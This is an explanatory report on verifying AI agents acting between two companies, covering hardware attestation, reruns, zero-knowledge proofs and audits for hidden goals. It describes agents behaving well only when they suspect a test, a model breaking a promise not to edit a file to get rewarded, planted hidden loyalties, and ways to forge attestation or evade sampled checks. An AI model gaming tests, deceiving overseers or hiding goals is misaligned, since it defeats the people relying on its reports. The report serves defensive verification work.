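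Sometimes it is better to measure only part of the software. In Jin and Duan's system, the chip measures a public wrapper program but not the developer's agent, which loads later and stays secret. The wrapper handles all the agent's inputs and outputs, including its tool calls. The scooter maker could put its cap of 400 controllers in such a wrapper and keep the weights and the prompt secret. However, the agent must not be able to bypass the wrapper. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent able to run commands inside the enclave might do so, and suggest accepting only prompts from the developer, not executable code.

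### What a valid report leaves open

Even if the measurement covers every part and every check succeeds, the bicycle maker knows which weights are running but no more about what they will do than it learned from reading or testing them. Bicakci stresses that attestation certifies that the correct model ran, not that it made a good decision. In Jin and Duan's experiment, the guardrail for content safety, a filter that checks an agent's inputs and outputs, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. A user could have had flawless proof that the filter ran on a response that it wrongly let through. A dishonest developer could also practise getting past the filter, because its code is public.

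Attestation also doesn't verify the agent's inputs. The purchasing program orders what its company needs, but the company tells it how much that is. If the scooter maker enters 800 when it needs 400, the attested agent follows its rule exactly and still hoards. A fixed cap limits the damage, but the figure can still be false. The scooter maker also controls the machine's network connection, so it can hold back messages or send the agent false information about stock. Bicakci's design records inputs for later disputes by storing a hash of each document as it arrived and another of the cleaned-up text the model received. It also flags hidden instructions. A similar record would show the bicycle maker which messages the agent received, but not whether they were true.

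An attestation report also covers only the machine that produced it, so a second agent elsewhere could still place another order, as could an employee by telephone. A supplier can prevent this by accepting only orders signed by the attested agent, but other suppliers may not require a signature. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes a system called AEGIS that attests whether an agent's observed actions fit its authorised job and looks for patterns across agents on the same computing cluster. This would reveal a helper agent on that cluster, but not one outside it.

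The bicycle maker cannot stop the scooter maker from replacing its agent, but it would notice, because the new agent cannot sign with the old key. It can also send a new nonce shortly before midnight to check that the attested agent is still running. The possibility of replacement hardly matters for a single order, because the bicycle maker can wait for a signed message before its own agent commits. In a partnership over several years, however, the scooter maker will have good reasons to update its software, and each update changes the measurement. The bicycle maker then has to examine each new version or trust someone else to do so.

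### Audits tied to a running model

The tests that a counterparty runs on an agent are useful only if the same agent later makes the deal. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for connecting the tested agent to the one that makes the deal. The model's owner and the auditor each send encrypted files to an enclave that both have checked. The enclave runs the tests without showing the weights to the auditor or the test questions to the owner. It then publishes a report that links the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.

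When someone later wants to use the model, a new enclave fetches the audit report, hashes the weights, and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the report. Each answer comes with a report that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. The bicycle maker could use this to test the scooter maker's secret model on 500 secret purchasing scenarios on Monday, and to know on Thursday that it was dealing with the same model. The hash would also have to cover the agent's prompt, memory and settings.

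The prototype was slow and expensive to run. It used a compressed version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model on ordinary processors in Amazon's enclaves. It ran at 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second and $0.12 on a graphics processor without an enclave. Compression probably contributed to a drop in accuracy on a general knowledge test, from 58.9% to 51.4%. Most of the slowdown came from the lack of a graphics processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expected the overhead to fall to about five times with one that supports enclaves.

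*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used such hardware, an Intel processor with NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor, and measured an overhead of less than 11% for common operations. The system can attest to chat sessions, test results and changes to a model, such as further training or compression. If the scooter maker compresses its audited model to save money, a report can prove that the smaller model came from the audited one, although compression may have changed its behaviour.

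*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot that tested whether Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) could evaluate a model in an enclave without revealing their files to each other. The non-profit OpenMined supplied the software. Anthropic and the institute both reviewed and signed the test code, which then ran on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. In place of private files, the pilot used GPT-2 (a small public model from 2019) and five rows of a public biology dataset.

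The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The machines needed only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call. The pilot is useful evidence about these delays, but it provides little evidence of how well an enclave protects a valuable model. Two companies could spend half an hour on a large contract, but agents that make thousands of small deals would need their principals to approve the test code once and reuse it.

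### Use at scale

Attestation is further along in consumer services than in audits. Gloria Z reported in June 2026 that Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the start-up Tinfoil had AI services in production that use attested virtual machines. The user's app checks the attestation and only then opens an encrypted channel to the enclave. These companies want to prove that they cannot read their users' data, not to show a counterparty which agent is acting, but the checks for both purposes are nearly the same. A company that wants to attest its purchasing agent can therefore use technology that others have already paid to develop.

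The size of the best models has been the main technical obstacle. NVIDIA's H100 was the first graphics processor to support this kind of protection, which NVIDIA calls confidential computing, and Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at under 5%. But large models do not fit on one processor, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the H100's protection did not extend across several processors.

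NVIDIA's next-generation system, Vera Rubin NVL72, is meant to solve this by protecting a whole rack of processors as one environment. NVIDIA announced the feature in January 2026, and CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would start to offer the system in the second half of the year. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* later reported that production had begun. An NVIDIA talk at the Confidential Computing Summit in June 2026 still listed as a challenge attesting dozens of processors and network switches as a single system.

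Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, avoid the problem by running the model on unprotected hardware at nearly full speed and using an enclave only to check random samples of the work afterwards. These checks can miss cheating, and they detect it only after it has happened, so the method would suit the motor-controller deal only if the bicycle maker could still cancel or claim damages.

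An enclave can also make a small agent slower and more expensive to run. Jin and Duan's attested agent took 34% longer to respond on average and needed a server that cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for one that could run the same agent without an enclave. The enclave server cost 18.5 times as much, but still less than $5 a day, which is negligible for a company buying hundreds of motor controllers.

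### Whom the counterparty still has to trust

Attestation replaces trust in the scooter maker with trust in the chip's manufacturer. The bicycle maker has to assume that the manufacturer designed the isolation correctly and left no backdoor. If it doubts one manufacturer, it can ask for the same program to run on chips from two. A cheat would then have to defeat both chips, because differing results would reveal the fraud. However, using two chips makes secrets less safe, since a flaw in either is enough to leak them. Schnabl and colleagues point out this trade-off for their audits. Two chips are the better choice for a short public program, but the scooter maker would probably prefer one for secret weights.

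Attestation also assumes that the **signing keys** stay secret. Anyone who obtains a chip's private key can sign a report for any program, and the bicycle maker cannot tell it from a real one until the manufacturer withdraws the key's certificate. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* speculates that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep copies of their chips' root keys, and that a government could order them to hand over keys. Mistakes in the checking software have the same effect as a stolen key. According to the registry of AI services, one widely used checking program accepted statements from NVIDIA and Intel without verifying their signatures.

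**Side channels** are leaks through signals such as timing, power use or memory access patterns, which encryption does not hide. They could reveal the scooter maker's highest acceptable price or even a signing key. Manufacturers have fixed some with updates. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude side channels from their security analysis, leaving them to other defences. Trask and colleagues warn that large clusters may add new ones, because the timing of messages between processors can reveal information about a model.

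Physical access is currently the weakest point. In September and October 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks that let someone with physical access to a server obtain its signing keys and forge attestation reports. The equipment cost under $1,000. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one forged report contained a nonsensical program measurement, and Intel's checking system still gave it the highest trust level. SecurityWeek reported that the later attack also undermined the protection on NVIDIA's GPUs.

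Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel's announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeated that the company's protection does not cover physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. Software updates cannot remove the weakness, so it will remain for as long as these chips are in use.

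Most cloud customers can tolerate this because the machines stand in guarded buildings and their owner has little to gain from an attack. But in a deal between two principals, the machine's owner may want to cheat. If the scooter maker runs the enclave in its own server room, it has all the time and access it needs, and $1,000 is little compared with the value of a large order. The two companies would do better to rent machines from a cloud provider that neither controls.

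The bicycle maker then needs evidence of where the machine is, which a standard report from an Intel or AMD chip does not contain. Amazon and Microsoft add their own signatures, which show that the enclave runs in their cloud. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* compared these two with Google and found that Google's ordinary confidential machines had no such signature. At that time, Intel had published a specification that would let any operator sign for the machines it holds, but had not released the tools.

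With such a signature, the scooter maker would need help from inside the cloud provider to forge a report. Two buyers of bicycle parts can probably accept that risk, but rival states may not. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubted that existing AI chips were secure enough against attackers with a state's resources. Parties that cannot agree on any chip or host to trust need evidence that doesn't require trusting either, such as cryptographic proofs, which require far more computation than attestation for a large model.

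## Recomputation and cryptographic proof

The bicycle maker can rerun the scooter maker's agent and compare the results to check which agent acted. This doesn't require trusting anyone's chip. If the scooter maker wants to keep its model's weights secret, it can instead supply a mathematical proof that those weights produced the output.

Recomputation and cryptographic proof can only check output the agent has already produced, whereas attestation can show at 11 p.m. which agent will act at midnight. The companies would have to either let their agents decide earlier and hold the orders until the checks are complete, or check afterwards and agree on damages for cheating.

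Rerunning the twenty-line purchasing program takes an instant and gives the same answer every time. A large language model is harder to check because it may answer the same input differently each time.

### Rounding noise and shared seeds

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics processor splits its sums differently depending on how many requests it is handling at once, so the same request can produce slightly different scores for the next token. If two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding determines which one the model writes, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

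*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers sent the model Qwen-3-235B the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, even though the model always had to pick the most likely next token. If the bicycle maker's rerun gave a different order, the scooter maker could blame the difference on rounding.

In DiFR, the verifier avoids this problem by feeding the principal's whole reply into the model and checking each token given the text before it, so one early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. This is also often three to five times faster than generating the reply.

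The verifier also uses the same **random seed** as the agent, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. To choose the next token, the sampling program adds a random number to the model's score for each candidate and picks the highest total. If the model scores "400" at 5.0 and "800" at 3.0, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 1.1, the totals are 5.2 and 4.1, so the agent writes "400". In general, the program picks the token *i* with the highest *z*ᵢ = ℓᵢ + *T*·*g*ᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the model's score, *g*ᵢ is a random number generated from the seed and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. The same seed gives the verifier the same random numbers, so if the agent is honest, only rounding in the scores can make the verifier's result differ.

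For each token, the verifier calculates how far that token's total falls below the highest one. If the scooter maker reports "800" in this example, the gap is 1.1, which would be hard to explain by rounding. Rounding could explain a gap of 0.01.

In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as compressing the model's working memory to 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. A purchase order may contain only 50 tokens, so the method is better at detecting a principal that regularly uses the wrong model than at settling a dispute over one short message.

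Without a shared seed, the verifier can check only whether the reply is about as probable as the model's replies usually are. Karvonen and colleagues defeated such a check by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until the average probability of its replies matched the expected value.

The scooter maker must not choose the seed alone, because it could try seeds until one made the agent order double. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a system for proving model outputs, derives the seed from a number the client supplies.

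### Reproducing every bit

Allowing for noise leaves room to cheat. If the model gives nearly equal probability to 400 and 800, the scooter maker can pick the larger number and the verifier can't tell. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes two further risks. An agent could hide messages in its choices between nearly tied tokens, and a machine's owner could process unreported requests alongside the reported ones.

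Cankaya found that most of the variation isn't random at all. It depends on the order of the additions, and five pieces of information determine that order and the way the chip rounds:

- the model of processor
- the exact weights, in the format in which they run
- the way the operator divides the model among processors
- the versions of the software
- the number of requests processed together at each step

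If the principal records these, a verifier can reproduce the model's calculations down to the last bit. The first four rarely change while a service is running, and the fifth adds one whole number per step to the records. The principal doesn't have to use special settings that slow the model down. A few programs for compressed models are an exception, because they add partial sums in whatever order these finish.

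The verifier can repeat the calculation on different hardware. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor. In one test on a 4,000-token text, it computed 71 million intermediate values from one part of a small language model, and every value matched the graphics processor's. The principal can store a hash of one set of internal values from late in the calculation as a fingerprint of the whole calculation, and the verifier recomputes the hash.

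The result is then pass or fail, even for a single near-tied token. The emulator so far covers only "dense" models, which use all their weights for every token. Most frontier models use a different selection of weights for each token. Repeated runs of several such models on NVIDIA hardware gave identical results, so a verifier with the same chips can already check them this way.

Both kinds of rerun require the verifier to have the model's weights. That is easy if the scooter maker uses a publicly available model. Otherwise, the scooter maker has to give its model to the bicycle maker or to somebody both companies trust. The verifier also needs everything the agent read, including its prompt, its memory and the supplier's messages, along with any secrets in them.

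### How much to check

A verifier can rerun a random sample of the work. If a share *s* of it is false and the verifier checks *k* pieces, it finds at least one false piece with probability

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

With *s* = 0.1 and *k* = 50, this is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. The result is the same whether the principal handled a thousand requests or a billion, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. Rarer cheating takes more checks to detect. For a share of 1%, the verifier needs about 520 checks for the same probability, and for 0.1%, Cankaya calculates that 3,200 checks give 96%. Counting only the raw arithmetic, three server processors could rerun 3,200 average-length requests in a day for a model using 100 billion parameters per token, though Cankaya expects the emulation to multiply the computation required by at least ten.

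The formula gives good odds of catching routine cheating, but not a single decisive act. Suppose the scooter maker's agent calls its model 40 times during the negotiation and the company falsifies only the call that sets the quantity. A verifier that checks ten calls at random has a 25% chance of picking that one. Last-mile betrayal is even harder to catch by sampling, because the only falsified work is in the most valuable deal. Counterparties should therefore always check large deals and the calls that set their terms, and sample the rest.

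The principal must also fix its records before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Some systems avoid a round of messages by computing the sample from a hash of the principal's own records. A dishonest principal can then falsify a record, see whether the sample would include it, and try again with slightly different records if it would. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured this attack on GPT-2 at 12.5 milliseconds per attempt. At that speed, evading a check that catches 99.5% of attempts would take about two and a half seconds on average. To prevent this, the principal should publish a commitment to its records first, and the verifier should then supply a fresh random number to choose the sample.

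### Two servers, one of them honest

A counterparty that can't run the model can give the work to two servers and assume only that at least one is honest. Each server publishes a commitment to its list of intermediate results. If the final answers agree, the counterparty accepts them.

In **refereed computation**, the counterparty has two servers run the same computation. If their final results differ, the counterparty asks both for the result at the halfway point. If those results match, the first disagreement comes later, and otherwise it comes earlier. Repeating the question narrows the dispute to one small operation, which the counterparty calculates itself. For a computation of a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents such a protocol for neural networks.

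The assumption suits two companies that distrust each other, because each can choose one server and needs to trust only that one. But the bicycle maker's chosen server must then hold the scooter maker's weights. The servers must also round numbers identically, or two honest servers will produce different results.

### Proofs about secret weights

With a zero-knowledge proof, the scooter maker can show that its model produced an output without giving the weights to anyone. The usual scheme has four steps:

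1. The principal publishes the model's architecture *A* (the arrangement and sizes of its layers) and a cryptographic commitment to its weights, Com(*W*).
2. The agent receives an input *x* and produces an output *y*.
3. The principal computes a proof π that weights matching the commitment, used in architecture *A*, turn *x* into *y*.
4. The counterparty runs a checking program on *A*, *x*, *y*, Com(*W*) and π, which accepts or rejects. It never sees *W*.

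*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) lets the principal keep the input secret too, by publishing only a commitment to it. Each layer has its own proof, which starts from the commitment to the previous layer's result, so the principal can't change the values between layers.

A short proof can cover billions of multiplications because a random test can detect a wrong answer much faster than repeating the work would. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose the principal claims that *Y* = *WX*, where *W* is a table of weights and *X* holds the values entering the layer. The verifier picks a random row of numbers *r* and checks whether *rY* = (*rW*)*X*. This takes far less work than computing *WX* because each multiplication involves a single row and a table, not two full tables. If even one entry of *Y* is wrong, the two sides almost certainly differ, provided the numbers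 in *r* come from a large enough range.

This test requires knowing *W*. Proof systems extend it with **sumcheck**, which reduces a claim about whole tables, step by step, to a claim about a single value calculated from the weights. The principal then shows that this value agrees with the commitment. For operations other than multiplication and addition, the proof uses a public table of inputs and correct outputs, which has 65,536 entries in Wang's system. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the principal also uses random numbers to mask the values it reveals.

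These proofs work with whole numbers, so most systems first convert the model to an integer version with fixed rounding rules, which changes the agent. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection. The two versions would often phrase a message differently and might sometimes order a different quantity. If the bicycle maker tested the original and the proof covers the integer version, the proof doesn't show that it is dealing with the agent it tested, so the companies should test the version that will run.

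*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that a valid proof of consistency with secret weights also does not show that those weights are the large model advertised. The bicycle maker cares less about the model's size than about whether the model is the one it tested. It can check this by asking for a proof with every test answer and confirming that the order comes with a proof against the same commitment.

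### The price of a proof

Anchuri and colleagues measured zkLLM, a zero-knowledge system from 2024, on the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B. On a consumer graphics card, proving one inference took 388 seconds and checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. If an agent called its model 40 times, proving every call would take more than four hours on the same card.

Proofs became much cheaper in 2026. Solberg's system, Sable, proves a sequence of 4,096 tokens from the 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. Per parameter and token, it is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one ordinary processor core. Proving forty such calls would take just over an hour on one graphics processor and cost about $2.56, which is affordable for an order of several hundred motor controllers.

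Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, however. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model. If the model is public, this doesn't matter, and the bicycle maker can itself recompute the commitment to the weights.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which hides the weights. According to Solberg, it proves about 111 tokens per second on one H100 processor for a version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them per token. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. By default, each proof checks only one token, the one the model rates most likely after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply,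 but to a looser standard. Neither setting checks random sampling, so two companies using FlashProve would do best to have their agents always pick the most likely token.

A proof about the model alone doesn't cover the agent's surrounding code and tools. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves an agent's whole transcript at once. Its proof of a real coding assistant's run took 99.74 seconds to produce and 0.28 seconds to check. Like attestation, such a proof can't show that messages from the supplier were true.

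### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

Anchuri and colleagues replace the full proof with a few random checks. The principal commits to the value of every neuron during the run. The verifier picks an output neuron at random and recalculates its value from the neurons that feed into it:

*a*ⱼ = φ(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*a*ᵢ),

where *a*ᵢ is the value of a neuron in the layer before, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to neuron *j*, and φ is a fixed function. The verifier then picks one of those earlier neurons and does the same, until it reaches the input. Following a path in this way works better than checking scattered neurons, because similar models differ mainly in their later layers and a check on an early layer would usually pass.

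On Llama-2-7B, the principal needs 5.8 milliseconds for the commitment, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM's proof, and checking takes about 12 milliseconds. The counterparty gets a limited guarantee, which Anchuri and colleagues call "other-model soundness". The check can expose a principal that ran a model with substantially different behaviour, but there is no proof that it catches one that ran the wrong model and then invented values to pass. The researchers tried to construct such values for Llama-2-7B and tested them on about 3.5 million paths, and no attempt came close to passing. Every check also reveals some of the weights, so the method is not zero-knowledge.

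The experiments also showed that Llama-2-7B and its chat version, whose weights differ by about 5% on average, produce clearly different values. But if the scooter maker retrains its agent to hoard only after one particular message, the new version may behave too much like the old one for the guarantee to apply.

Lim and Yong give full proofs for a random selection of a model's parts. For Llama-2-70B, they divided the computation into 163 parts and proved five of them, the first and last plus three chosen at random. Proving them took 1,259 seconds, and checking the proofs without the weights took 46.3 seconds. If exactly one of the other 161 parts is false, the sample includes it with probability 3/161, or 1.9%. Including it at least once with 95% probability would take 160 independent audits of the same computation.

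*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), by an independent researcher, also relies on sampling. It checks the model with its normal rounding, so the company doesn't have to serve an integer version, and it keeps the weights and hidden prompts secret. It guarantees only that the share of the work that is false is below a public threshold. At the default of 0.5, a principal could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens in every reply, and still pass.

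The same formula gives the number of samples. Song assumes a cheater can make up to 2⁶⁴ attempts and requires the total chance of success to be below 2⁻⁴⁰, so each attempt can have only about a 2⁻¹⁰⁵ chance of succeeding. With *s* = 0.5, that takes 105 samples from each of three groups, or 315 in total. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raises the total to 2,073 samples and makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

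These thresholds suit a customer who suspects a provider of saving money with a cheaper model, since the provider gains little unless it cheats on much of the work. But in the motor-controller deal, the scooter maker gains by changing one number in one message. Song says the system does not protect against small changes to the output, so a purchasing agent needs a proof or an exact rerun that covers every token of the order.

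### Proofs about training

When the scooter maker updates its agent, it might want to prove that the new version is the old one trained further on only a month of ordinary purchasing records, with no secret training to hoard.

The most direct evidence is a record of training that others can replay. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose developers made every step of its main training repeatable bit for bit. They released the data and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) for every 100 steps, so anyone can rerun any step on ordinary hardware, but the main calculations ran several times slower than usual. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applies selective replay to outsourced fine-tuning. In its tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the replays reproduced all 2,100 steps exactly, and the repeatable arithmetic made those training runs 9 to 11% slower. An auditor needs the weights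 and the data for these checks.

A zero-knowledge proof can keep both secret, but it has to cover the calculation of every weight change as well as the model's output. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training iteration of an image-recognition network. At that speed, 100,000 iterations would take almost three years.

Fine-tuning is more manageable to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds to prove a step on 2,048 tokens. At that rate, one machine would need about 47 hours to prove 10,000 steps. It can then combine the proofs into one that a laptop checks in 132 milliseconds. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, it reports proving times of 122 to 249 seconds and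 checking times below four seconds. These proofs can show that a model came from a particular starting point, data and procedure, but not how the resulting model will behave.

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) uses a signed description of the data to link a commitment to the model's weights with an authorised dataset, without proving each training step. The guarantee covers where the training data came from, but not whether the developer followed a stated training procedure.

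zkLLMPoT also leaves out the training steps, although its full title calls it a "proof of training". The developer first commits to the finished weights. An auditor, who has already fixed a scoring rule, then picks a set of test texts, and the developer proves the score that the committed weights achieve on them. In symbols, the proof certifies that

*v* = *L*(*f*(*S*)),

where *S* is the set of texts, *f* is the model with the committed weights, *L* is the scoring rule and *v* is the score. It doesn't certify which data the developer used, how it trained the model, or how the model would score on any other texts. For the main operations in this calculation, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

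The score is informative because the developer fixes the weights before seeing the test texts, so it can't tailor the weights to them. Unlike in an attested audit, the developer does eventually see the texts and could train its next version on them, so each update must be tested on new ones.

### Comparison of the methods

| Method | Who must hold the weights | Whom or what the counterparty must trust | What it shows |
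|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun with a shared seed | Principal and verifier | Whoever does the rerun | Over many tokens, the outputs fit the stated model and settings, apart from rounding noise |
| Bit-exact rerun | Principal and verifier | Whoever does the rerun | Each checked output follows exactly from the stated weights, inputs and software |
| Refereed computation | Both servers | At least one of the two servers | Which of two conflicting results is correct |
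| Full zero-knowledge proof | Principal only | The cryptography and the checking program | The committed weights turn this input into this output |
| Random-path check | Principal only, though each check reveals some weights | The cryptography, and experiments suggesting that faked values fail the check | The principal did not run a substantially different model |
| FlashProve-Next at default settings | Principal only | The cryptography and the published limits on rounding error | Less than half of the computation and less than half of the tokens are false |
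| Replay of training steps | Developer and auditor | Whoever does the replay | The checked steps followed the stated data and procedure |
| zkLLMPoT | Developer only | The cryptography and the auditor who picks the texts | The score of the committed weights on those texts |

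## Evidence about what the agent is trying to do

Even with proof that the scooter maker's committed weights produced the order, the bicycle maker doesn't know what the agent is trying to achieve. Evidence about an agent's objective comes mainly from audits, tools that measure activity inside the neural network, and the reasoning that agents write down before they act.

### An agent that expects a test

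Suppose the bicycle maker's engineers test two purchasing agents on 500 invented shortages, and both order only what their company needs every time. One agent, the sharer, does this because it aims to share scarce parts. The other, the hoarder, aims to get as many controllers as it can. It orders modestly because it expects a test, and an agent that fails the test will never place a real order.

Both agents satisfy the behaviour claim in all 500 situations, but only the sharer satisfies the objective claim. The hoarder acts differently when a message contains something no tester would have invented, such as the tracking number of a real delivery, because it then concludes that the order is real. Another 500 invented shortages wouldn't distinguish the agents, since the hoarder would pass those too. If the hoarder could never tell a test from a real order, it would have to show restraint in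 both, and its motive would hardly matter. A test record is therefore weaker evidence the better the agent is at recognising tests.

Recent models often recognise evaluations. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news service 凤凰网科技, reports UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) results from a pre-release test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was in an evaluation. Neo Research found the same ability in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

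Recognising a test can change what a model does. In the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat on a task. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 behaved much as the hoarder would, though peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it tentative.

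*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured substantially improved the results if the description was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong. The bicycle maker should therefore hide the purpose of a test even if it can't hide the test. For example, it could place the chance to hoard in what looks like an exercise about delivery dates.

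Another way to separate the sharer from the hoarder is to change what they believe. Apollo Research, a safety lab, did this with OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which 钛媒体 described in *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026). The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the company's leaders valued honesty, but the automated grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other set swapped these preferences. A model trying to satisfy its developers should do what the leaders value in both cases, while a model trying to score well should do what the grader rewards.

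In one programming test, a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training promised a supervisor not to edit a certain file, but could finish the task only by editing it. It broke the promise in 87% of runs when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The bicycle maker could adapt this experiment by teaching one copy of the scooter maker's agent that buyers check every order and another copy that nobody does. But the bicycle maker would need permission to retrain the agent's weights, and retraining might change the agent's aims.

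### Why a counterparty is worse placed than a developer

A developer that audits its own model wants to find any hidden aim. It has the training data and earlier versions of the model, and it knows whether anyone prepared the model for the tests. The bicycle maker has none of these advantages. The scooter maker chose the agent and may gain if the audit misses something. Because researchers publish many of the tests, the scooter maker may also know them and may have trained the agent to pass.

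An auditor's level of access to a model makes a large difference to whether they can find a hidden goal. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the US think tank FAI, describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. Teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. Most outside auditors can only question the model, and a counterparty will usually be in the same position.

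Running the audit in an attested enclave, with the training data included, could narrow the gap. However, in an audit for hidden objectives, each question depends on the last answer, so the companies would have to agree in advance on an automated investigator and on how much of its findings the enclave may release. The scooter maker could also hand over a cleaned-up version of its training data, unless a proof of training links the data to the weights.

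The auditor's independence matters too. FAI points out that the US agencies able to test models for hidden loyalties also buy from the developers and regulate them. An agency with enough access to check a model's behaviour may also be able to influence that behaviour. For the purchasing agents, neither company should choose the auditor alone.

### How the tools work

**Behavioural probing** means sending the agent messages and studying its replies. An auditor with more control than an ordinary user has three further techniques:

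- With **prefilling**, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "What I haven't told the buyer is", and lets the model continue.
- With **user sampling**, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. This can reveal what sort of users appeared in its training.
- With **text completion**, the auditor removes the chat format altogether and lets the model continue a piece of raw text, outside its usual role as an assistant.

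Interpretability tools work on the network's **activations**, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that breaks these numbers down into recognisable parts. It rewrites a list of activations *a* as

*a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …,

where each *d*ᵢ is a fixed pattern that often corresponds to a topic, and each *f*ᵢ is the strength of that pattern in the current text. Nearly all the strengths are zero, so an auditor can look at the few that remain. A pattern for "rival companies" that became active during a routine order would be a reason to investigate.

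**Steering** changes the model's activations instead of just reading them. The auditor records the activations on pairs of contrasting texts, such as honest and dishonest answers, and takes the difference. Adding this difference to the activations during a conversation pushes the model towards honesty, and the auditor compares its replies with those it gave without steering.

**Activation readers** translate activations into words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "What is this model planning?" A natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description instead. Both can be wrong, and an auditor has no correct answers to check them against.

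### Searching for 14 hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well such tools find deliberately hidden behaviour. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. Others depend on the circumstances. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

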